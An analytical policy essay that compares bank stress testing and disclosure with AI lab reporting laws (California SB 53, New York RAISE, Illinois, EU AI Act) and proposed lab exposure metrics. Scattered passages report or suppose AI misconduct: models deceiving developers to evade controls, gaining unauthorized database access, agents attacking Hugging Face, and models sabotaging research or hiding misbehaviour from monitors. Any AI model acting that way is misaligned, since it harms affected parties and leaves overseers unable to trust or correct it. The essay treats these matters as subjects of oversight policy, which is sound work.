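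On September 30 the Fed adopted the changes largely as proposed, by six votes to one. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists the main provisions. Besides the yearly public comments, banks with large trading books will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Fed will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two tests, starting in 2028 so that the average includes only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. It expects requirements to swing about half as much from year to year, with no material effect on their overall level.

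Averaging over days, as in the leverage ratio, makes a brief manipulation less useful. Averaging over years delays changes in a bank's buffer. If the bank's projected loss rises from 2 points to 4, its buffer at first reflects a loss of only 3. The Levy Economics Institute warns that requirements will therefore lag when risk is rising. They will also lag when risk is falling, so averaging is a problem mainly if the Fed needs to respond quickly to a danger its test has only just detected.

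### Why the tests missed rising interest rates

In February 2023 the Fed published that year's stress test scenario, a deep recession in which short-term interest rates fell nearly to zero. A month later Silicon Valley Bank failed after rates had risen sharply.

The bank was not yet part of the annual test, but this scenario would have helped little even if it had been. Longdate loses about 4 on its bonds if rates rise by two points and gains about 4 if they fall by two. Because rates fall in the recession scenario, the test would have made the bank's most dangerous asset appear to protect it from losses.

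Central banks usually cut rates in a recession, so the scenario was reasonable for that case. But rates can't rise and fall at the same time, so Schuermann concludes that a supervisor worried about both inflation and recession needs at least two scenarios. The 2023 test was well designed for another danger, the collapse in demand for city-center offices after the pandemic, but inflation was also well known by then.

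A second scenario alone would not have caught the problem. Losses on unsold bonds often don't count against capital, so a bank could have passed a rising-rate test while insolvent at market prices. The test also estimated losses over nine quarters, but the run on Silicon Valley Bank took days. To catch the problem, a supervisor would have had to assume higher rates, value the bonds at market prices and ask what would happen if depositors left.

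The Fed has since tried additional scenarios to explore risks, including one that combined recession with inflation, but it still sets capital using a scenario in which rates fall. The Levy Economics Institute found that the projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026 because of higher projected revenues rather than lower losses. High long-term rates had raised banks' income, but the calculation left out much of the damage to the value of their assets.

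### Severe scenarios, mild results

The economist David Aikman thinks stress tests have a more general fault. In another essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), he describes the Bank of England's 2021 test, which added a second global shock to the damage from the pandemic. In this scenario, world growth fell by about seven standard deviations by historical standards. Yet UK banks' main capital ratio fell by only five or six points and their leverage ratio by about one point, and every major bank stayed above its hurdles.

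Aikman writes a stress test as a function:

Δ*k* = *f*(*S*)

*S* is the severity of the scenario, Δ*k* is the change in banks' capital and *f* is the set of assumptions testers use to get from *S* to Δ*k*. He objects that *f* gives implausibly small losses when *S* is extreme. For example, a model might project that recessions of severity 1, 2 and 3 would cost banks 2, 4 and 6 points of capital, while the real losses would be 2, 5 and 15 because lenders withdraw and everyone sells at once in the worst recession. Data from mild recessions would fit both patterns, so a good record in ordinary times doesn't show that the model works in a catastrophe.

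The seven-standard-deviation figure overstates how improbable such a shock is, since world output had suffered a comparable collapse only a year before. But that collapse also supports Aikman's point, because markets stabilized in 2020 only after central banks intervened on an enormous scale. He also cites SRISK, an estimate based on share prices, which put UK banks' capital shortfall in a severe market fall at £50–60 billion. Share prices can be low because investors expect poor profits, not only because they fear a crisis, so SRISK is stronger evidence that investors disagreed with the test than that the test was wrong.

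He offers two explanations. The first is wishful thinking about everything outside the scenario:

- Large foreign banks do not collapse, and funding markets keep working, though at a higher price.
- Banks know in advance when the recession will reach its lowest point.
- Banks let their capital buffers absorb losses and cut dividends as intended. In the pandemic, regulators imposed restrictions on dividends because they did not trust banks to do this.
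- Banks' own models, fitted mostly to calm periods or to crises that governments softened, still work in extreme conditions.

The second explanation is that supervisors test a system they are responsible for. If many banks fail the test, people will ask why the supervisors let them become so weak, and officials gain little from upsetting markets. In 2016 the Bank of England found that three banks had some capital inadequacies. In 2017 no bank needed to strengthen its capital, and by 2021 the Bank was calling its test a "cross-check" on its existing judgement that the system was resilient. Aikman notes that the International Monetary Fund, which does not supervise the banks, found in October 2020 that about 30% of the world's most important banks would fall below an 8% capital ratio. The scenario and banks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, and Aikman doesn't accuse officials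 of rigging the results.

Another explanation is that banks have become much safer. Schuermann's figures show common equity in the US banking system rising from $486 billion in 2006, or about 5% of assets, to $2.1 trillion in 2024, or about 9%. Aikman accepts that this is possible but doubts that banks would cope so well with such an extreme shock. A defender of the tests could also argue that regulators make scenarios extra harsh to offset the models' optimism. That works only if modeled losses keep rising fast enough as the scenario gets worse, which Aikman disputes.

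### Maps and reverse tests

Aikman would shift the effort from certifying banks to finding their vulnerabilities. Each bank would report its sensitivity to specified shocks, such as a fall in commercial property prices or a disruption in funding, to help build a map like the one in "Risk Topography". Smaller, separate shocks keep models closer to the data they were built on and make the answers easier for outsiders to compare and challenge.

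He pairs the map with reverse stress tests, which start from a bad outcome and ask what could cause it. Take Longdate's insolvency as the outcome, and suppose its other 60 of assets are loans. With *r* for the rise in interest rates in percentage points and *c* for the percentage of the loans' value lost, its 6 of equity disappears when:

2*r* + 0.6*c* = 6

The bank fails if interest rates rise three points, if it loses 10% on its loans, or if rates rise 1.5 points and it also loses 5% on its loans. The supervisor can then ask how likely each combination is, instead of arguing over a single official recession scenario.

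The equation just adds up the losses, so it leaves out the case where a rise in rates frightens depositors and forces Longdate to sell its bonds. Someone has to think of that case, and reverse tests are useful partly because they make people look for such routes to failure. The European Central Bank designed an exercise on geopolitical risk as a reverse test, asking banks for plausible events that would reduce their capital ratios by three percentage points.

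Schuermann supports reverse tests too, but would keep the conventional test and improve it. His recommendations are more practical:

- Use three to five scenarios, and average the two that hurt each bank most.
- Cover three years in quarterly steps, so that the test shows when losses arrive before the income to absorb them.
- Have supervisors and banks each build models, and study where the results differ.
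- Test the largest banks every year and the next tier every other year.
- Publish more, but stop short of telling banks how to optimize their results.

To free up resources for the extra scenarios, Schuermann would simplify the models and documentation, which he thinks give a false sense of precision. Aikman also distrusts the models. But they differ over how to use the results, since Schuermann still wants tests to help decide how much capital banks hold and considers reverse tests less useful for that.

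Barr would separate the tests from binding capital requirements and raise the fixed requirements to compensate. The legal case for publishing the models would then disappear, and banks would gain less from gaming them. But a bank might also have less reason to fix a weakness that the test revealed. In 2009, by contrast, a bank that fell short had six months to raise the missing capital.

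## What must AI labs already disclose?

As of December 2026, two sets of rules require frontier labs to report on the dangers of their models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and the European Union has been able to fine labs under its AI Act since August. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four laws specify which documents a lab must produce but mostly let the lab choose its own tests, units and wording.

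### Three state laws with a common core

California's SB 53 (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning but not inference. Most of the duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must:

- publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and follow it
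- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarizing their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside testers
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

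SB 53 requires each lab's framework to explain which capability thresholds the lab uses, how it chooses safeguards and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Each lab sets its own thresholds, and the law doesn't limit how high they can be, but the state can penalize a lab for breaking its framework.

The revenue test leaves a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would close. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and earned nothing could train one of the most powerful models in the world. It would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But its transparency report could omit any risk assessment and give only basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

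The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not meet this definition, even though the damage would total $2 billion, because each theft is a separate incident.

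California's legislature declared that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law it passed doesn't set standard tests or units. One lab could test whether its model helps novices with laboratory work and report "moderate" risk, while another could give its model a written biology exam and report that it scored below "level 3". Both would comply, and nobody could tell from their reports which model was more dangerous.

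New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the lab's practices "in detail", and a lab needs the state's agreement to report less often on internal use. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

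New York also requires a "disclosure statement", which is closer to a business registration than to a risk report. A lab lists its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and renews the statement every two years.

Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois act adds two requirements that bring it closer to financial disclosure. Labs must provide their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, and from 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year. A machine-readable format makes reports easier to collect, but the results still can't be compared if the labs measured different things.

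Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identifies California's main weakness as the lack of a systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit addresses part of this weakness, since the auditor will see unredacted documents and report whether the lab substantially complied. But the auditor mainly checks compliance with the law rather than measuring how dangerous the models are. A lab with a vague framework might pass more easily than one that made specific promises.

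### When an incident counts

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical terms. The theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's most capable model, the lab would therefore not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was injured or killed.

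The other parts of the definition cover harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A break-in of this kind that injured nobody, caused limited damage and involved no deception of the developer would probably not meet the definition.

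Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they are the main source of data on how often safeguards fail. Banks similarly test their risk models by counting VaR exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's estimate, which are far more common than bankruptcies. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

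### The European version

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

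A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The report explains how the lab identified and analyzed the risks, which safeguards it uses and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The lab must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. The public gets only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

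Europe therefore collects more information than the states but publishes less. It also defines incidents more broadly. Under the code, a lab must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if no one is injured.

Under the code, labs must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. If one lab reports a "moderate" risk of a large cyberattack and another reports a 1–3% chance of €1–5 billion in damage, the AI Office can challenge either estimate, but it can't add them together, and it can't rank the labs without first deciding what "moderate" means.

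| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Labs above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; fines in August 2026 |
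| Who gets the reports | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | The AI Office; the public gets some summaries |
| Regular reports | With each new model; on internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit | With each new model; normally every six months for the most capable |
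| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a lab to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

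For the smallest company subject to California's full duties, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than a day's sales. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is about ten minutes of sales. The European maximum fine for the larger company would be $1.5 billion. A state could penalize a lab for several violations, and a public lawsuit would damage its reputation, but the fine alone would not deter a lab that wanted to hide a serious danger. The Basel penalty for underreporting VaR was much larger and had the same weakness.

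### What investors learn

Securities law also requires a lab that sells shares to the American public to disclose material risks, but the purpose is to inform investors. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court treated a fact as material if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company.

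Under this test, harm to other people matters mainly to the extent that it would cost the company money. Imagine a lab worth $500 billion with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of harm to other people. If courts would make the lab pay only $5 billion, the expected cost to its shareholders is $5 million a year, or 0.001% of the company's value. The expected uncompensated harm is $95 million a year. A careful lawyer might still disclose the risk, because the accident could also lead a government to shut the lab down. But a bigger accident doesn't always mean a bigger loss for investors, because they can't lose more than the value of their shares.

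By contrast, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage. If a failed model cut a lab's market value by $2 billion and did no other harm, the loss would be material to investors but would not count towards the states' $1 billion threshold.

Anthropic's planned share sale is the first major test of securities disclosure for a frontier lab. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In an amended S-1 that November, the company disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up, and Anthropic said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

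This is important safety information, and it shows that a securities filing can contain more than generic warnings. It is ambiguous for investors, because someone worried about losing control of AI would see research that speeds itself up as a danger, while a shareholder may see it as an advantage over competitors. Anthropic also set the threshold itself, so a reader can't tell whether another lab has reached the same point without announcing it.

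In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports, redacted to protect details such as training methods, and aims to have credible outside reviewers examine them. These reports may reveal more than the S-1 about danger to the public, but Anthropic chose their contents and can revise the policy.

A company that has warned investors about a danger is also harder to sue when the danger occurs. Companies therefore tend to list every risk they can think of and give little indication of which ones are large. An investor might learn that misuse of a lab's models could cause serious harm without learning how many people have access to its most capable model.

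In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how they define AI, how their boards oversee it and what material effects it has on their operations and customers. The recommendation doesn't bind the SEC, whose chairman, Paul Atkins, was wary of writing special disclosure rules for each new technology. These disclosures would help investors understand how an insurer uses AI to handle claims, for example, but they weren't designed to measure the danger from a frontier lab. They would also be hard to compare, because each company would define AI for itself.

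The AI Disclosures Project, which the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss run at the Social Science Research Council, also proposes AI items for company filings, using financial accounting as its model. In a 2023 essay, "You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand", O'Reilly argued that regulators should first require regular reports on the measurements AI companies already use to manage their systems, and then develop common standards. Those figures should be fairly reliable at first because the companies depend on them, as banks depended on their own estimates of default risk before regulators based capital requirements on them. But labs would initially report different measurements, and a rule about company filings would generally not cover labs that stayed private.

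### What Washington might add

Congress has considered bills on both disclosure and testing. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, first introduced in the House in 2023, would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing program before releasing advanced systems, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse.

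In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic's November disclosure covers the same subject. The states' summaries of internal-use risk might touch on it, but no state requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI. Singer and colleagues list the possible automation of AI research among the problems California still has to address.

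Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Trump administration's AI task force. By mid-October, the task force was concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows what mandatory filings can achieve. But current law gives him little power to make every lab answer the same questions about danger to the public.

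A federal law could also displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states can let labs meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if that substitute also required independent audits.

### How much the labs publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on 100 items about how they build, test and distribute their main models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 41, down from 58 the year before.

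| Company | 2025 score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

Some of the fall in scores reflects changes to the items and to the list of companies, so it doesn't prove that labs became more secretive. The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show how well the law works. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything the index covers, but the labs with the most capable models chose not to.

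A company can score well even if its models are unsafe or its disclosures are inaccurate. Pérignon and Smith found that banks disclosed more about their VaR over a decade, but the figures didn't get any better. An index that counts disclosures could miss the same problem in AI. A lab that ran one weak test and described it fully could outscore a lab that ran ten good tests and kept the details private.

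Singer and colleagues defend California's decision to let labs design their own practices, because the labs have much of the expertise and officials could easily lock in bad rules. They expect the government to verify what the labs report, and describe the law as a first step towards better evidence. But they consider basic questions unsettled, including how detailed a framework must be, and say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Since finishing work on the report, one writer has joined the California office that receives labs' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

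John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good argument against telling labs which safeguards to use, but a weaker one against standardizing what they report, as Pillar 3 does for banks.

### Which figures could anyone compare?

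Very few of the required disclosures use a common unit, and the only one that uses anything like a common shock is unrelated to AI.

| Item | Common unit | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in EU model documentation | Operations | None |
| Energy used in training, in EU model documentation | Megawatt-hours | None |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | None | None |
| Estimates of systemic risk in EU model reports | None; the lab chooses the format | None |
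| State summaries of risk from internal use | None | None |
| Market risk, in SEC filings | Dollars | Partial: a company that chooses sensitivity analysis normally tests a change of at least 10% |

Training compute and energy use describe what went into a model, not what harm it could do. Once Anthropic's shares are public, Item 305 may require it to report market-risk figures, such as how much it would lose if interest rates rose, but no rule will require it to report how much harm could follow if someone stole its best model.

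The states share a definition of harm, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but they use it only to decide which risks a lab must consider. They don't ask labs how many of their systems could cause harm on that scale, or how that number would change if a particular safeguard failed.

The confidential summary of internal-use risk is the closest thing in American law to the quarterly filing that a disclosure regime would need. It comes at regular intervals, covers the company rather than a single release, and goes to a government office that can keep it secret, but it doesn't require every lab to answer the same questions. New York might be able to add common questions without another law, because the RAISE Act allows its new office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A lab could object that the legislature meant occasional documents,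 not a new system of risk figures, and a court might agree.

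## What could an AI lab report as its exposure?

A bank's accounts tie its assets to its capital, so any loss on the assets falls first on its owners. Mehta accepts that "AI capital" is harder to verify than financial capital because an AI lab has no such accounting identity to audit. The counterpart of assets would be everything through which a lab's models could do harm: the agents it runs, the systems those agents can change, the customers who rely on them and the stored weights. The counterpart of capital is less clear. It could be the money the lab has to compensate victims, or the staff, monitors and shutdown systems that limit the harm.

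Exposure doesn't measure likelihood, so a lab can count its agents without first settling how likely they are to misbehave. This is an advantage because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI.

| Level | What a lab would count | Does it have the figure today? |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | Agents at work at once, and agent-hours per quarter | Probably, from its computing records |
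| Permissions | Actions agents may take, and the human review each one needs | In pieces, spread across teams |
| Automated research | Share of code and research that AI does without human steering | Sometimes for code, rarely for research |
| Outside dependence | Customers and systems that rely on one model | Customer numbers, but only part of what customers do |
| Weight security | Copies of the weights, and the people and agents who can reach them | Probably, from access records |
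| Incidents | Attempts by models to get around controls, per million agent-hours | Only the attempts it detects |

### Agents and their permissions

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest published list of such measures. It proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. One is how a lab divides its computing among activities such as training, serving customers and running its own agents. Labs probably track this closely already to control costs, so agent-hours should be fairly easy to work out.

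A count of agents depends heavily on the definition used. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, independent investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files during the incident, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). A separate investigation estimated that about 700 took part in the attack. A lab could also report one agent or ten, depending on whether it counts the helpers that an agent starts. A total of agent-hours depends less on such choices.

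The count is more useful when reported with the time a lab needs to stop its agents. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, 1,200 agents could do nearly 12 agent-hours of work. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to notice a problem. If that took an hour, the agents would already have done 1,200 agent-hours of work, so a short halt time is reassuring only if detection is also fast.

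A lab could report what its agents are permitted to do, since some permissions let them do more damage than others. Chan and colleagues suggest that each lab list the actions its AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs or opening sensitive data, and the human approval each action requires. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. A permission list would show how much of that computing the agents control and whether anyone has to approve how they use it.

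Labs have to make these decisions anyway, so compiling them is mostly clerical work. But the written rules may not match practice. If an engineer approves 300 requests a day without reading them, the list still records human approval for every action. Labs would also have to describe actions the same way. Otherwise, one lab might list "modify code" as a single entry while another splits it into twenty.

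### How much of the work AI does

Companies already publish figures for AI-generated code. AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers review that code, so the 75% doesn't measure how much work is done without human control. A better figure came from Google DeepMind in October 2026. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt, so about 12% did not.

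Even that percentage can fall while exposure rises. If a lab makes 1,000 changes a week and 12% have no human steering, 120 changes a week have none. If agents then help it make 5,000 a week and the share falls to 10%, that number rises to 500. A filing would need the number as well as the share, and some way to distinguish a corrected typo from a rewritten safety filter.

Companies also use different units. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes a target at Meta for 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted". A change for which an engineer only asked an agent to check one line might count towards Meta's figure but add nothing to Google's.

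Writing code is also only part of research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test was an early version and covered only one technique, but the result shows how a lab could truthfully report that AI writes most of its code while people still supply most of the new ideas.

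Statements about the overall effect are even harder to compare. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The next month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true, because AI can help at many steps without speeding up the whole process much, and the lab's work may have changed in between. The two statements don't share a common measure, so readers can't tell whether both are true.

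Labs hold better evidence than they publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help other developers move faster. A confidential filing could avoid that problem, but it would not resolve the ambiguity of the evidence itself. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

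Chan and colleagues also suggest a measure that needs no judgement about who wrote what:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending

A lab that spends $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 80%. This is the easiest figure to standardize, and labs can calculate it from their ordinary accounts. The share should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or the lab does a bigger training run, so it is a weak measure of danger.

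Most of these measures record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that the measures could also change very little at a critical moment. Suppose AI does nearly everything in a lab except choose the direction of research, and this remaining human task limits the pace of progress. Automating it would change the reported share by only a few points but might speed up progress enormously.

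No one knows what level is too high, either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and its ability to oversee agents, but has not proposed values at which they would trigger limits. Disclosure needs such values less than a rule does, because a regulator can learn from a figure that triples in a year before deciding where to set a limit. But Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that experts still disagree about what AI's growing role in research will lead to, so the regulator might not know whether the tripling was alarming.

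### Customers, weights and incidents

A lab's billing records show how many customers use a model and how much, but not what would happen if the model failed. A million people who use it to polish emails would be inconvenienced, while one hospital network that uses it to schedule emergency care might be in serious trouble. Each lab could report something like Duffie's list of ten counterparties, naming the ten outside organizations that would suffer most if its main model failed and stating whether each has a substitute ready.

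A substitute model may fail at the same time as the one it replaces. Mehta lists connections between labs that a regulator should watch for, including common cloud providers, overlapping training data and shared tools for building agents. If the same trick for getting past safeguards works on models from two labs, switching between them gives a customer little protection, and neither lab can detect the shared weakness from its own records alone.

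A lab could report how many copies of its model weights exist and how many people and agents can access them. Fewer is generally safer, but ten careless people may be more dangerous than a hundred who work through a locked-down system. In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed a more meaningful scale of five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker the lab could probably keep out. But placing a lab on that scale takes expert judgement, and the details behind the grade would help a thief, so only the regulator should see them.

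Incident counts are the most direct evidence that something is going wrong, but also the easiest to misread. Chan and colleagues propose that labs record each attempt by an AI system to subvert research, such as sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour, along with its severity and how staff found it. A lab that looks harder will find more attempts, so to adjust for this, it could instruct a model to attempt sabotage and measure how often its monitors notice. Suppose two labs each find 40 real attempts in a quarter. If the first lab's monitors catch 80% of planted attempts and the second's catch 20%, the likely totals are 50 and 200 real attempts.

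This correction is rough, because a model that hides misbehaviour on its own initiative may hide it better than one following a tester's instructions. It is still much better than comparing 40 with 40. Chan and colleagues think incidents are a promising subject for confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Labs would then have less to fear from reporting an honest count.

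### Mehta's three metrics

Mehta combines some of these ingredients into three scores for each model that a lab uses internally. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), is meant to show how far the damage could spread if the model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective training compute, *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

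The second score, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = Σ *h*ᵢ × *ι*ᵢ × *α*ᵢ

For each group of testers *i*, *h* is the number of hours, *ι* is a weight for independence from the lab and *α* is a weight for access to the model. Testers who can inspect the model's internals get an access weight of 1, while those who can only send it ordinary queries get 0.2.

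The third is the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure or give it unfamiliar tasks. Safe behavior includes refusing harmful requests and using tools with restraint.

Mehta's worked example is an imaginary research agent called Model X, with a training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself, so *A* is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to an automated pipeline that feeds production systems, so *R* is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The best estimate is:

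ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

Mehta uses the top of each range instead, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Mehta intends the method to count incomplete disclosure against the lab. The range for autonomy is wide because the lab only partly disclosed what tools the agent can use.

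The testing hours look like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is under-tested. Its ARS is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in short exchanges but less reliably during long tasks. Mehta would respond to the three results by tightening controls on the model. The thresholds and access weights are all illustrative.

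### Testing the metrics

Multiplying by a number close to zero makes almost any model look safe. A model as autonomous as any in the industry, with the same training compute as Model X but locked in a sandbox where *R* is 0.001, would have an ECAR of 3 × 10²³, about a hundredth of the best estimate for Model X. That low score assumes that the sandbox holds, and a regulator would worry that it might not.

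Mehta recognizes this problem and proposes two remedies. The regulator would recalculate ECAR whenever a model's reach changed, and it would set a small minimum *R* for any model above a capability threshold. Mehta doesn't say how small. With a minimum of 0.05, the sandboxed model would score 1.5 × 10²⁵, still well short of the strictest tier. Reaching that tier would require a minimum of about 0.17. The second remedy also depends on a capability threshold, so ECAR can't fully replace threshold rules, which disclosure was supposed to make less necessary.

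Scaling *A* to the frontier causes a different error. Suppose the industry's most autonomous system improves from 10 to 20 on some fixed scale, and a lab's model improves from 7 to 14. The model's *A* is 0.7 both times, although it can now do twice as much without help. If another lab's model stayed at 7, its *A* would drop to 0.35 and that lab's ECAR would halve, although the model had not changed.

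Mehta considers it appropriate for a system-wide measure to move with the frontier. But Mehta also wants to detect surges by tracking the industry's total ECAR, and any growth in autonomy or reach that all labs share would not show up in that total. Mehta would also use capability tests and benchmark trends, but would then have to rely on them to detect most of the surge. A simpler solution is to fix the scale in a base year, as statisticians do with a price index, and let *A* and *R* rise above 1.

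ECAR also does not count the running copies of a model. 10,000 copies of Model X get the same score as one copy unless the extra copies can reach more systems. And since *C* covers training but not inference, ECAR has the same weakness that o1-mini exposed in compute thresholds.

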